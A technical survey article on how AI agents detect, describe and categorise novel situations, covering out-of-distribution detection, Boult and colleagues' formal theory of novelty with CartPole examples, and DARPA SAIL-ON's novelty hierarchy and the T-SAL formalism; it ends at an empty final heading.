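# How AI agents describe and categorise novel situations after detecting them

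## From detecting a novelty to describing it

Novelty characterisation is the step in which an AI agent that has noticed something outside its experience works out what is new about it and describes it in a form that the agent or a person can use. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, a self-driving car or a chatbot. A novelty is anything in the world, the input or the task that departs from what the agent has experienced or assumed. In detection, which comes before characterisation, the agent decides only that something is novel. In accommodation, the agent changes its behaviour or its model of the world so that the task can go on despite the novelty or with its help.

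*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) uses a robot that greets hotel guests to illustrate the difference between detecting a novelty and describing it. The robot greets guests by name when it recognises them. When its vision system flags a new face, it welcomes the guest, asks for a name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise the guest. But the flag indicates only that the input is unfamiliar, and a dog or a police officer would also trigger it, so the robot needs to classify what it has seen before it responds. It welcomes a person with luggage but does not respond to a person without luggage, because greeting that person is not its job. If it sees a moving object that is not a person, it notifies a hotel employee and learns to recognise the object for next time.

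The description "a moving object, not a person" does not distinguish a dog from a runaway trolley, but the robot doesn't need it to, since it would call the same employee in either case. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022), which presents a later version of the framework, changed the test to whether the object looks like an animal and kept the response. How detailed a description must be therefore depends on the available responses. This can be measured by regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. A coarse description adds no regret as long as everything it covers calls for the same action. The luggage test fails that standard when a guest has left his bags in the car, because it groups him with people who call for a different action.

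Liu and colleagues conclude from this that designers can work backward from the few things a self-driving car can do, mainly slowing down, stopping or swerving, to the characteristics it must be able to detect.

The framework pairs each characterisation *c* with a response *r*. The characterisation describes the novelty in terms of what the agent already knows, and the response is a plan of action based on that description. If the agent cannot characterise the novelty, it uses a default response. The robot does nothing or reports to staff, and the car slows down. The pair is provisional, because the results of the first actions may change the description. The 2022 version has separate modules for relevance, characterisation, adaptation and risk. "Self-initiated" means that the agent starts learning after deployment without waiting for engineers to retrain it.

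The hotel robot is a thought experiment, but the group did build a text interface for simple commands. When a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and the program cannot match the command to an action, it identifies the part it can interpret, then offers a choice between switching the kitchen light off and switching it on. The user's choice becomes a training example. If the program's confidence in this partial interpretation is low, it asks the user to rephrase. The demonstration is modest, and Liu and colleagues concede that a physical agent might need many classifiers and a rich model of its world before it could describe novelties usefully.

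### Why detection usually ends in a number

Most machine-learning systems rely on the closed-world assumption that every class that occurs in use was present in training. Formally, $Y_{test} \subseteq Y_{train}$, where $Y_{train}$ is the set of class labels in the training data and $Y_{test}$ is the set that occurs in use. In the narrow sense, which suits classifiers, an open world is one where at least one class in $Y_{test}$ is missing from $Y_{train}$. In the wider sense, it is a setting where things can occur that neither the agent nor its designers anticipated, including new rules and new goals.

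A classifier trained under the closed-world assumption cannot reject an input. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for this kind of failure, explains that such a classifier can assign an input from an unknown class to a known one with high confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of naming a dish.

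An open-set recognition system must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that would be very unlikely under the training data's distribution. The two tasks are nearly the same for image classifiers. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten, while OOD researchers often bring in a second dataset. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran leading methods on both tasks and found that performance on one correlates strongly with performance on the other. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, report that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection in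 work with models such as CLIP, which matches images to text. In that work, "out of distribution" means outside the classes that the user has named, regardless of what CLIP saw in training.

Some detectors use the classifier's own confidence as evidence of novelty. Others measure how far the input's internal representation lies from those of the known classes, or how badly a generative model reconstructs the input. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most modern detectors reduce this evidence to a single score $o(x)$ and flag the input when $o(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. The hotel robot's framework likewise computes a novelty score against each known class, keeps the smallest, and declares the input novel if that score reaches the threshold.

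If the novelty score is the distance from the average member of a class, an image that is far too dark can get the same score as one that is far too bright. The standard tests measure only how well a method separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so a method does not score higher for also identifying what the unfamiliar ones are.

After detecting a novelty, an agent needs to know what kind it is, because the right action depends on it. Under covariate shift, the inputs change (lighting, noise, style) but the relation between input and label stays the same, so cleaning up the image may be enough. Under semantic shift, the inputs contain classes or concepts that were absent from training. Cleaning up the image won't help in that case, so the agent has to set the input aside or learn the new class.

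Jaziri and colleagues checked how much of this distinction the scores preserve. They tested detectors for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on inputs including flipped photographs, photographs with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, handwritten digits and butterflies. The detectors separated these inputs well from ordinary CIFAR-10 images. But the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, and accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers used a clustering algorithm or a small neural network to identify the kind. Flipped photographs did still score closer to normal than digits or butterflies.

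They also prove a general limit on any single statistic $\phi$ of the input. If many inputs share the same value of $\phi$, one can move probability among them in two different ways to produce two new distributions, different from each other and from the training distribution, without changing the distribution of $\phi$. No test that uses $\phi$ alone can tell the three apart. This is limited evidence about characterisation, because such a test would also fail to detect either shift. The overlapping scores are better evidence for shifts that a detector does catch.

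Some detectors provide more than a score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) presents a detector that computes its score from counterfactuals, which are versions of the input altered until the classifier's verdict changes. The same counterfactuals help to explain why the detector flagged the input. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes a more typical refinement, which ranks a score against held-out familiar data to produce a p-value that bounds the rate of false alarms. This makes the score more trustworthy but doesn't explain why the input was flagged.

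### Forms of description

The simplest description is a category label, such as "animal" or "sensor fault", from a list the agent already has. The agent can use the label to look up a ready-made response, but a novelty may not fit any category on the list.

Attributes can help when no label fits. For a car that meets an unknown object on the road, Liu and colleagues focus on whether the object is moving and in which direction. The car can wait for a moving object to clear the road, but waiting for a fallen crate would be pointless. The car can also use resemblance, reacting to an object that looks like a pig as it would to a pig.

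An agent can also create a new class. Category discovery, which *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?* (2025) treats as an extension of OOD detection, groups unlabelled inputs from unknown classes into new classes. This helps mostly at later encounters, when the agent can recognise another member of the class and collect more examples to learn from. At the first encounter, a new class is of little use because it has no name or response attached to it. The hotel robot avoids this problem by asking the guest for a name.

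Agents that plan often hold a domain model, an explicit account of the entities, actions and rules of their environment. They can describe a novelty as an edit to that model. The edit may change a parameter, such as when gravity is weaker than assumed, or a rule, such as when a capture in chess now removes the capturing piece as well. Model repair is the search for edits that make the model agree with what the agent observed. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) summarises two systems that do this, HYDRA and Coltrane. HYDRA looks for model changes that make its expectations match observed behaviour again, and Coltrane learns minimal changes to its domain model. Edits are useful because the planner can compute new plans from them, even for situations that have not come up yet, but a wrong edit will spoil those plans.

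Last, an agent can describe a novelty in a sentence. A sentence can express things for which the agent has no category or parameter, and a person can check it. A person can also describe the novelty to the agent. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a car comes upon a black patch on the road and asks its passenger what it is, and the passenger answers that it is tar. If the car has no knowledge of tar, it can't work out how to drive from the word alone and has to ask what to do.

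### From rejection to revision

Research on open set recognition began with rejecting inputs that belong to no known class. An IEEE journal published *Towards Open Set Recognition* in July 2013, and in 2015 Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* went on to address how a system can learn new classes after detecting them. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017.

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019; published at AAAI 2020) calls for agents that revise their own expertise after sudden, lasting changes in their environment. The main example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. It strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and the chemistry around a volcanic vent degrades its batteries.

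Langley describes the task for an agent whose expertise works well enough in the usual range of settings, but whose environment has changed without warning. From limited experience of the changed environment, the agent must work out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will restore acceptable performance. Relearning everything by trial and error would take far too many runs and is unnecessary, since most of the old expertise still holds.

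Langley's agent needs four elements: performance, monitoring, diagnosis and repair. If a vehicle keeps veering to the right, monitoring detects the mismatch between its expected and actual course. Diagnosis, here an older name for characterisation, generates candidate causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and selects among them. Repair then gives the vehicle a current-sensitive controller or a new propeller model. Langley argued that researchers had studied each of these abilities in isolation but had not combined them in one system.

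The paper drew on plans for SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In DARPA's announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (14 February 2019), programme manager Ted Senator imagined a chess game whose rules change midway, so that the board grows or rooks start to move like bishops. An AI system must first recognise that the world has changed, Senator said, and "the second thing it needs to do is characterize how the world changed." After that, the system adapts its response and updates its world model.

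The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed on 15 March. It defined novelties as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. Open-set classification was too narrow for this definition because it could detect letters among digits, or an animal species missing from the training set, but did not apply to changes in environment, task, context or goals. DARPA planned 42 months of work in three phases. Some teams would build test domains and software to generate novelties, others would build the agents, and a government team would check the results.

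SAIL-ON ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder and colleagues count ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, with a firewall between them. The firewall addressed a known weakness of earlier experiments, in which the people who designed an agent often also invented the novelties it faced. The interactive test domains were Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly, the pole-balancing task CartPole and the shooter game ViZDoom. The perceptual tests were image recognition and activity recognition, and there was a separate military domain.

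The call was for agents that could identify, characterise and respond to novelty, but its initial plan for metrics covered only identification and response. In the final phase, the agents also had to describe each novelty, using a hierarchy of eight types and a language agreed with the teams that ran the domains. Being able to describe novelties did not significantly improve how well the agents adapted to them.

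## New to whom, and whether it matters

Whether something is novel depends on who meets it. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) therefore treats novelty as specific to an agent. A guest's face, for example, may be new to one hotel robot and familiar to another. The paper also separates novelty from rarity. A chief executive's salary is an outlier among a company's salaries, but it isn't novel because people know about it.

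An agent can also fail to sense a novelty, or sense one that makes no difference to its task. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues cover these cases by defining novelty separately for the world, the agent's observations and its internal state, and by using regret to measure whether the novelty matters. Unlike definitions based on changes to the environment, theirs test whether a given situation is novel but do not generate new situations. They argue that any list of possible changes must be incomplete, because the listed changes already form a closed world.

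### From the world to the agent's internal state

A world state $w_t$ is a list of numbers describing the task-relevant part of the world at time $t$. The agent never has direct access to this state but receives an observation $x_t = P(w_t)$, where the perceptual operator $P$ stands for the sensors and any processing before the data reach the agent. Two world states that differ only in something the sensors miss produce the same observation.

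The agent also has an internal state $s_t$. A state recognition function $f_t$ takes the observation and the current internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action. For a classifier, the action is the class it reports. $N$ is the set of internal states that mean "this is novel". For a classifier that relies on the closed-world assumption, $N$ is empty.

The agent's experience $E_t$ is the record of every world state it has been through up to time $t$. This record is external to the agent and can hold more than the agent remembers. If the hotel robot deletes its pictures of a guest, it will flag his face as new on his next visit, but he is not new under this framework because $E_t$ still includes his earlier visit.

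Two dissimilarity functions compare a new world state $\check{w}$ with an earlier one $w$. $D_w$ compares them directly, and $D_o$ compares them after they have passed through $P$. Both depend on the task, so two states can have zero dissimilarity if they differ only in ways that are irrelevant to it. The new state is a world novelty if

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w,$$

where $\delta_w$ is a threshold. In other words, even the closest match in the agent's past is too different, and a single similar experience is enough to make the state familiar. An observation novelty meets the same condition with $D_o$ and its own threshold $\delta_o$.

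Agent novelty occurs when $f_t$ puts the agent into one of the states in $N$, or when the agent has no internal state that fits the observation. It does not involve a distance. If the agent confidently assigns the input to the wrong known class, there is no agent novelty.

The framework has three kinds of regret, because the best available action depends on what one knows. World regret uses the true world state. Observation regret uses only sensor data, and its standard is the best agent working from that data. Agent regret is the actual agent's regret, which can be higher than observation regret if the agent uses its data badly.

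### A pole on a cart

Boult and colleagues apply the definitions to CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The world state includes gravity (9.8), the cart's mass (1.0), the pole's length (1.0) and mass per unit of length (0.1), the force of a push (10.0), any other horizontal force on the cart (normally 0) and the time between updates (0.02 seconds). It also includes the limits of the task, which require the pole to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

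The agent observes only four values, $x = (z, \dot{z}, \phi, \dot{\phi})$, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It cannot observe gravity or the force of its own push, so it can notice a change in either only through how the four values develop over time.

The straight-line distance between two world states would be a poor measure of dissimilarity here. It depends on the choice of units, and it would make the same world look new whenever the pole started at a slightly different angle. Boult and colleagues use prediction error instead:

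$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(P(T(M(w, \check{x}_t), a^*_t)) - P(T(M(\check{w}, \check{x}_t), a^*_t))\big)^2\right]$$

Here $w$ is the familiar world, $\check{w}$ is the new one, and $\check{x}_t$ is an observation the agent makes in the new world. $M$ copies the four observed values into each world and leaves hidden parameters such as gravity unchanged. $T$ then applies $a^*_t$, the action an optimal agent for the familiar world would choose, in both worlds, and $P$ reads off the four resulting values. The dissimilarity is the squared gap between the two results, averaged over time and different starting positions. Any two states from the same world have a dissimilarity of zero.

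Suppose the cart is at rest with the pole upright, and a push has only half its usual force. The model of the familiar world predicts twice the speed that the cart and pole actually pick up, and the squared difference between the predicted and actual speeds is included in the average. In the simulations, dissimilarity grew as the true push force moved away from the value the agent assumed, and it grew in the same way for an added horizontal force.

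The effect on performance was different. Boult and colleagues tested a near-optimal agent that cannot adapt. Before each move, it simulates one push in each direction and chooses the one that would bring the pole closer to upright, giving a small weight to the pole's angular velocity and none to the cart's position. The simulations always use the parameters of the familiar world. The agent still performed just as well after reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push force, which surprised the researchers. Performance collapsed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past its limit.

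Changing the push force probably matters little because the agent only has to rank two pushes. The pushes are equal and opposite, so multiplying both by the same factor changes the predicted speeds but not the ranking. An added horizontal force breaks this symmetry, and the agent did worse the further that force was from the value it assumed. If the added force is greater than 10, it exceeds the agent's own push, and the pole will fall whatever the agent does.

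Regret measures this difference. If the old policy has zero regret in the new world, the agent can ignore the novelty, and an accurate description of the new push force would not help it balance the pole. If the regret is above zero, the agent can improve by updating its model. Whether regret is zero depends on how the task defines loss. In CartPole, the loss is 0 until the pole or the cart crosses a limit, then 1. If the loss also counted how far the pole swings, the same change in push force could matter.

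### Types of novelty

Boult and colleagues combine world, observation and agent novelty with high or low world regret and observation regret. This gives 32 combinations, many of which share a name. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applied the types to software that transcribes handwritten pages. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj and colleagues, 2022) applied them to software that recognises activities on video. The cases below come from these two papers.

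| Type | Condition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty occur together | A video classifier correctly flags its first clip of someone blow-drying hair |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | Something off camera makes a whole sports team stop and stare |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | A sensor error shifts the colours, and the classifier flags a familiar activity as new |
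| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | The classifier sees someone ironing hair and takes it for brushing |
| Managed | World novelty with very low agent regret | A transcription program meets a new language in characters it knows |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | A transcription program keeps mistaking a stain for a character |

An ignored novelty may be harmless. The CartPole agent ignores a change in gravity with no loss of performance, so the novelty is both ignored and managed. But the classifier that misses the hair iron also ignores a novelty, so the label "ignored" does not show whether the agent was tolerant or mistaken.

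Faux novelties can still require a response. If a sensor starts to distort colours, nothing in the scene is new, but the agent has a faulty sensor. The framework also leaves some doubt about how to classify such a fault, because it stores the agent's hardware settings in the world state. A broken camera could count as a world novelty if $D_w$ takes the hardware into account, and as a faux novelty if it doesn't.

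The definition of nuisance novelty is the least settled. Boult and colleagues define it as a significant disagreement between the two regrets, in either direction. Prijatelj and colleagues describe a camera that someone has knocked over, which rotates the picture. If the classifier keeps reporting new activities when people are doing familiar ones, its regret is high while the world regret is low. The opposite can happen in CartPole when an invisible pendulum sometimes hits the pole. An agent might do the best it can with its four observations and still lose poles that a better-informed agent would have saved.

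Prijatelj and colleagues also use "nuisance" more loosely for any novelty that is irrelevant to the task, such as a dancer's new shirt. The pendulum is relevant to the task, so it would be a nuisance only under the regret definition. The difference matters for experiments because an agent should always learn to tolerate a nuisance in the loose sense, but it should not tolerate the pendulum if there were any way to find out about it.

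Prijatelj and colleagues tested how well two video classifiers, X3D and TimeSformer, tolerate visual changes. They altered clips of familiar activities using six visual transformations that were absent from the classifiers' training. Both classifiers became less accurate, especially when the colours were inverted or the picture was rotated, though blurring had little effect on TimeSformer. The activities had not changed, so an ideal classifier would have given the same answers. The test counted wrong labels but did not check whether the classifiers would have reported new activities.

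### What only an outside observer can know

Judging world novelty and world regret requires access to the ground truth. Boult and colleagues assign this judgement to an oracle, and in an experiment the evaluators who introduced the novelty usually make it. The agent has only its observations and its internal state. It can't tell a unanimous novelty from a faux one, because in both cases $f_t$ has put it into a state that means "novel", and by definition it does not notice ignored novelties. The types are therefore useful for sorting test results, but an agent could not use them to describe what it has met.

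Prijatelj and colleagues add a type called unverifiable novelty, which the agent correctly reports even though its sensors can't register it. The agent may have made a lucky guess or used knowledge that its designers built in. If the novelty is just outside the camera's view, the agent may be able to confirm it later by turning the camera.

The results also depend on choices people make. Each combination of dissimilarity functions, thresholds and regret functions defines a different theory of novelty, and Boult and colleagues accept that there are infinitely many for any task. In one of their examples, the CartPole world contains a second cart and pole, which the agent cannot observe and which never affect the first. A change to the second pole is an imperceptible, managed novelty because it doesn't affect the agent's performance. If the evaluators also deduct points for failing to detect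 the change, it becomes an imperceptible nuisance novelty, even though the world and the agent are the same as before.

This is a weakness for anyone who wants the framework to settle whether something is novel. Prijatelj and colleagues hold that no universal theory is possible and that each domain needs its own definitions. In handwriting, for instance, world regret can be the character error rate. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024) collects versions for other domains, including image captions and Monopoly. The framework does provide a list of things that researchers must specify before they can compare their claims.

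### What an agent can estimate for itself

An agent can approximate observation regret, especially if it later learns the right answers. But the best decision on limited data can still turn out badly, so the agent may calculate some regret when there should be none.

It can also set thresholds from its own normal experience. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, developed a method for this after criticising the original framework, which gave no way to choose thresholds and compared each new state with all past ones, at an impractical computing cost. In their three-dimensional CartPole, the cart moves around a floor among independently moving balls. The agent recorded 64 variables over 3,000 normal trials, including positions, velocities and errors in its own predictions. For each variable, it fitted a Weibull distribution,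 a standard model of extreme values, to the 100 most extreme readings. A threshold for any probability $p$ follows from the fitted curve:

$$\delta_a = \mu + \sigma\,(-\ln(1-p))^{1/\xi}$$

The parameters $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ give the location, scale and shape of the curve, and a reading above $\delta_a$ is more extreme than a fraction $p$ of the extremes that the curve predicts for normal play. Single readings were too noisy, so the agent accumulated evidence across variables and episodes before it declared the world novel. When the researchers first tried a normal distribution instead of this curve, the agent raised false alarms in every test trial.

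In this version, agent regret is the share of time the agent failed to keep the pole balanced. The agent counts as robust if its regret stays within two standard deviations of the average for a baseline agent in the normal world, which it can check without an oracle. But to establish that something is a nuisance novelty, an evaluator must still show that world regret has also changed significantly.

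In a blind test of 360 runs, the agent raised no false alarms and detected all the novelties in which the balls were different or moved in new ways, such as by attacking the cart. It missed nearly all changes in relations and interactions between objects. Those changes had little effect on its balancing, so the researchers classed them as nuisance novelties. The abstract's claim that the system detects many nuisance novelties is hard to reconcile with these results. Boult and colleagues suspect that the agent missed the interaction changes because it pooled the data from all the balls. Thresholds learned from normal experience can therefore detect only changes that affect the variables the designers chose to record.

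Some agents use a simpler test. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), the agent learns rules that predict the effects of its actions. It declares a novelty when the same rule fails $n$ times in a row, or when the same observed state leads to a failed prediction on more than $n$ consecutive visits, with $n$ set to 2 by hand. This test needs no oracle, but a higher $n$ would make the agent slower to react and a lower $n$ would lead to more false alarms. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) treats the same trade-off mathematically by deriving how many samples it takes to identify known and unknown models.

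*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) ranks a robot's recorded interactions by regret to find the prediction errors that most damaged its decisions. Ordinary regret requires a reward function, which some planners lack because they choose movements by likelihood. The paper's measure instead scores each decision from 0 to 1 against the range of behaviour that is likely in its context. In one illustration, ordinary regret didn't show that one of two poor decisions was worse than the other, while the new measure gave them 0.56 and 0.34. Because the ranking uses recorded interactions, it can help a robot's designers choose which past failures to learn from, but it can't guide the robot's first response to a novelty.

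## Category schemes for what has changed

Boult and colleagues' framework classifies novelties by who can perceive them and how much they affect the task. Other schemes instead classify them by which part of the world has changed, so a new obstacle on the road and a driver with a new destination get different labels.

SAIL-ON needed a category scheme because it defines novelty as a violated assumption, which covers almost anything. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe the Monopoly simulator they built for the programme and explain that agreeing on categories was one way to narrow the definition.

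### The SAIL-ON hierarchy

The final version has eight types of novelty in three groups. Within each type, the novelty may be a new class, attribute or representation. Holder and colleagues illustrate this version with chess.

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without goals | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | Things with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
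| | Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static properties of the relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| | Interactions | Dynamic properties of behaviour that affects several entities | A capture also removes the capturing piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements that do not depend on specific entities | Every three turns, all pieces shift forward one square |
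| | Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| | Events | Series of state changes that are not all the direct result of an agent's choice | Captured pieces return after a delay |

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) reproduces the programme's working definitions from January 2022. Something is an agent if it pursues a goal, and even random exploration can be a goal. A pendulum has no goal, so its swing is not an action. Another object of a type the agent already knows is not an object novelty, so a second white queen would not qualify.

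Despite its name, the hierarchy does not rank novelties by difficulty. DARPA wanted a theory of novelty that included measures of how hard each kind is for AI systems, but Holder and colleagues report that there is still no clear way to measure this in advance, partly because difficulty depends so much on the agent. The teams instead added easy, medium and hard versions within each level, as *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes.

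*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes Scenario Zero, a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. One novelty lengthens the missiles' range to an average of 50 km in the easy version, 55 km in the medium version and 60 km in the hard one.

### Earlier versions

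The hierarchy in DARPA's 2019 call was a prototype. DARPA warned that levels might be missing, redundant or in the wrong order, and that the hierarchy left out dimensions such as whether a novelty is local or global and how often it occurs. It invited applicants to propose alternatives and made the teams that built the test domains jointly responsible for revising the hierarchy.

An undated, unsigned web page, *novelty-generator*, appears to reproduce the prototype. It lists ten levels: instances, classes, attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Its wording for classes and representations matches the definitions that Kejriwal and Thomas quote.

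In Monopoly, a class novelty could be a new kind of building besides houses and hotels. A representation novelty changes how the game specifies entities and features, for example by scrambling the order of the locations on the board. Kejriwal and Thomas consider this category more relevant to visual games such as Angry Birds, where one could turn the picture upside down.

Their main example of an attribute novelty is a change of colour. A Monopoly player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two dark blue properties. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, each becomes the only property of its colour, so its owner can build on it immediately. If both turn lime green, the rules for building on them work as before, and an agent that can't adapt can keep playing as long as its software accepts the new colour. Both changes belong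 to the same category, so the category doesn't show whether the agent needs to respond.

The final hierarchy no longer has separate levels for classes, attributes and representations, because each can now occur within any of the eight types. For example, Boardwalk's new colour is a new attribute of an object, and the missiles' longer range is a new attribute of an agent. The prototype mixed up which part of the world changed with how it changed, and the later version separates them.

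The sixth type also changed. Chadwick and colleagues list it as "rules", meaning global constraints that affect all entities, such as no-fire zones, limits on when anyone may engage, and a delay before any entity can fire. The January 2022 version instead has "environments", which covers changes that may affect the whole task space but do not depend on a specific entity. Both versions circulated at the same time, and *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* still listed "rules" in December 2023.

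The new name, "environment", covers more kinds of change, such as wind that blows over half a battlefield, which is not a constraint on all entities. It also removes a likely source of confusion, since most changes to a game are changes to its rules in the ordinary sense. For example, the chess variant in which a capture removes both pieces changes the rules, but the hierarchy puts it under interactions. *novelty-generator* describes interactions as the "rules of the games".

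### Changes as edits to an environment

The programme's definitions were informal, and teams applied them by different standards. Molineaux and colleagues set out to make them exact with the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL). T-SAL borrows heavily from PDDL, a family of languages for describing planning problems to software.

A T-SAL environment has two parts, a domain and a scenario generator. The domain lists the types of object, their properties, the actions that agents can choose, the events that change something instantly without anyone choosing them, and the processes that change something gradually. The scenario generator sets up each run by drawing the objects and their starting values from probability distributions. It also contains the formula that scores each agent.

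An R-transformation edits the domain. The 30 kinds of R-transformation add, remove or change elements such as a type, an action's precondition, an event's trigger or a process's effect. A T-transformation edits the scenario generator, for example by replacing a distribution or the scoring formula. Designers can apply a sequence of R- and T-transformations, and the novelty is the difference between the environment before the sequence and after it.

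Molineaux and colleagues describe Mudworld, in which rovers cross a six-by-six grid. Each cell has a 30% chance of being muddy, and mud cuts a rover's speed roughly in half. Raising the chance of mud to 60% would be a T-transformation, while making mud drain the rover's battery would be an R-transformation.

This difference matters to an agent that detects novelty through failed predictions. After the first change, its model of what mud does is still correct, and only the frequency of mud is unfamiliar. After the second, the model is wrong, and the agent will plan badly until it repairs the model.

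Eight logical tests then assign a sequence of edits to the types in the hierarchy. The tests for objects and agents are nearly identical. Each requires a new type, property or starting distribution that is relevant, meaning that it appears in a condition for an action, event or process, or affects the score. A new colour that does neither fails the test.

An action novelty changes the preconditions or effects of an action that the agent under test cannot perform itself. A relation novelty involves a property that links two or more entities and that nothing in the domain alters. An interaction novelty changes how an action affects a property that links two or more entities. Any replacement of the scoring formula is a goal novelty.

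### A test on CartPole

The tests for environment and events depend on what triggers a change. Molineaux and colleagues illustrate the environment test with a "gravitational jump" in CartPole, which tips the pole at regular intervals. They build it from these edits:

1. Add a clock, a number that belongs to no cart, block or agent.
2. Add a process that raises the clock by one per unit of time.
3. Add an event that occurs when the clock passes 20. It adds 5 to the angle of the pole and resets the clock to zero.
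4. Start the clock at a random value between 0 and 20.

The test first identifies the environmental functions. These are quantities that belong to no particular entity and that no action can alter. Let $Env$ be the set of environmental functions, $Pos$ the set of functions that give positions, and $F(e)$ the set of functions that appear in the triggers of an event $e$. The event is environmental if

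$$F(e) \cap Env \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad F(e) \subseteq Env \cup Pos.$$

In other words, at least one trigger must depend on an environmental function, and none may depend on anything except environmental functions and positions.

For the jump, $F(e)$ contains only the clock. The clock belongs to no entity, and pushing the cart does not alter it, so it is in $Env$. Both conditions hold, so the jump is an environment novelty. It fails the event test because that test requires at least one trigger that an agent's actions can directly affect.

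If the jump tips the pole only when the cart is moving, $F(e)$ contains the cart's velocity as well as the clock. Velocity is not a position, and it is not in $Env$, because it belongs to the cart and every push changes it. The second condition therefore fails, and the jump becomes an event novelty. Molineaux and colleagues give a similar example, a "gravitational anomaly" that travels along the track and pulls only on moving carts.

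This distinction could be useful to an agent, which cannot prevent the original jump but could in principle avoid the second version by keeping the cart still when the clock runs out. To draw the distinction, though, the agent would have to discover that velocity was one of the triggers, and the four values it observes do not include the clock.

### Where the categories blur

The hierarchy's designers intended the types to be mutually exclusive, but in practice they overlap. Chadwick and colleagues list a missile launcher that becomes mobile under actions, and one that becomes mobile and moves closer to the jet under interactions. These arguably belong in different categories because only the second launcher responds to the jet. But any launcher that moves will change its distance from the jet, so the jet would need to watch it for some time to tell whether it was approaching on purpose.

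Chadwick and colleagues treat broken sensors in a similar way. A sensor that sends the jet no data is a relation novelty, and one that sends false data is an interaction novelty. They acknowledge that some novelties fit several levels, and they assign each of these to the level that fits best. They also say the hierarchy may not cover every novelty.

The chess examples have the same problem. A new opening strategy is a form of behaviour, so it could belong under actions, but the table lists it under agents. The opponent's slower play could just as naturally count as a new attribute of the opponent.

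Formal tests do not remove the overlap between categories. If another agent's action gains a new effect on a property that links two entities, the change passes the tests for both actions and interactions. In an example that Molineaux and colleagues classify as an action novelty, each agent starts with a budget of 100 units of force, and every push uses some of it. But the budget is a new and relevant property of agents, so it passes the test for agents. It arguably fails the test for actions, because that test excludes actions the agent under test can perform, and the budget applies to every agent.

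Formal and informal versions of a scheme can also disagree. The chess table lists swapped starting positions as a relation novelty. In T-SAL, however, a piece's position changes whenever it moves, so position is not a static property and the swap seems not to qualify as a relation novelty. Molineaux and colleagues classify a comparable CartPole change, in which every cart starts within two units of a block, as an object novelty.

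The classification also depends on how the modeller represents the environment. Weakening gravity is an environment novelty if gravity is a single global number, but an object novelty if the model records a separate gravitational pull for each cart, even though the poles fall in exactly the same way. Molineaux and colleagues report that modelling choices have sometimes changed the category. They say an earlier scheme of their own, which describes an environment before and after a change along a set of dimensions, leaves less room for interpretation. However, that scheme does not include the categories that people find intuitive.

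### Is a fixed scheme a closed world?

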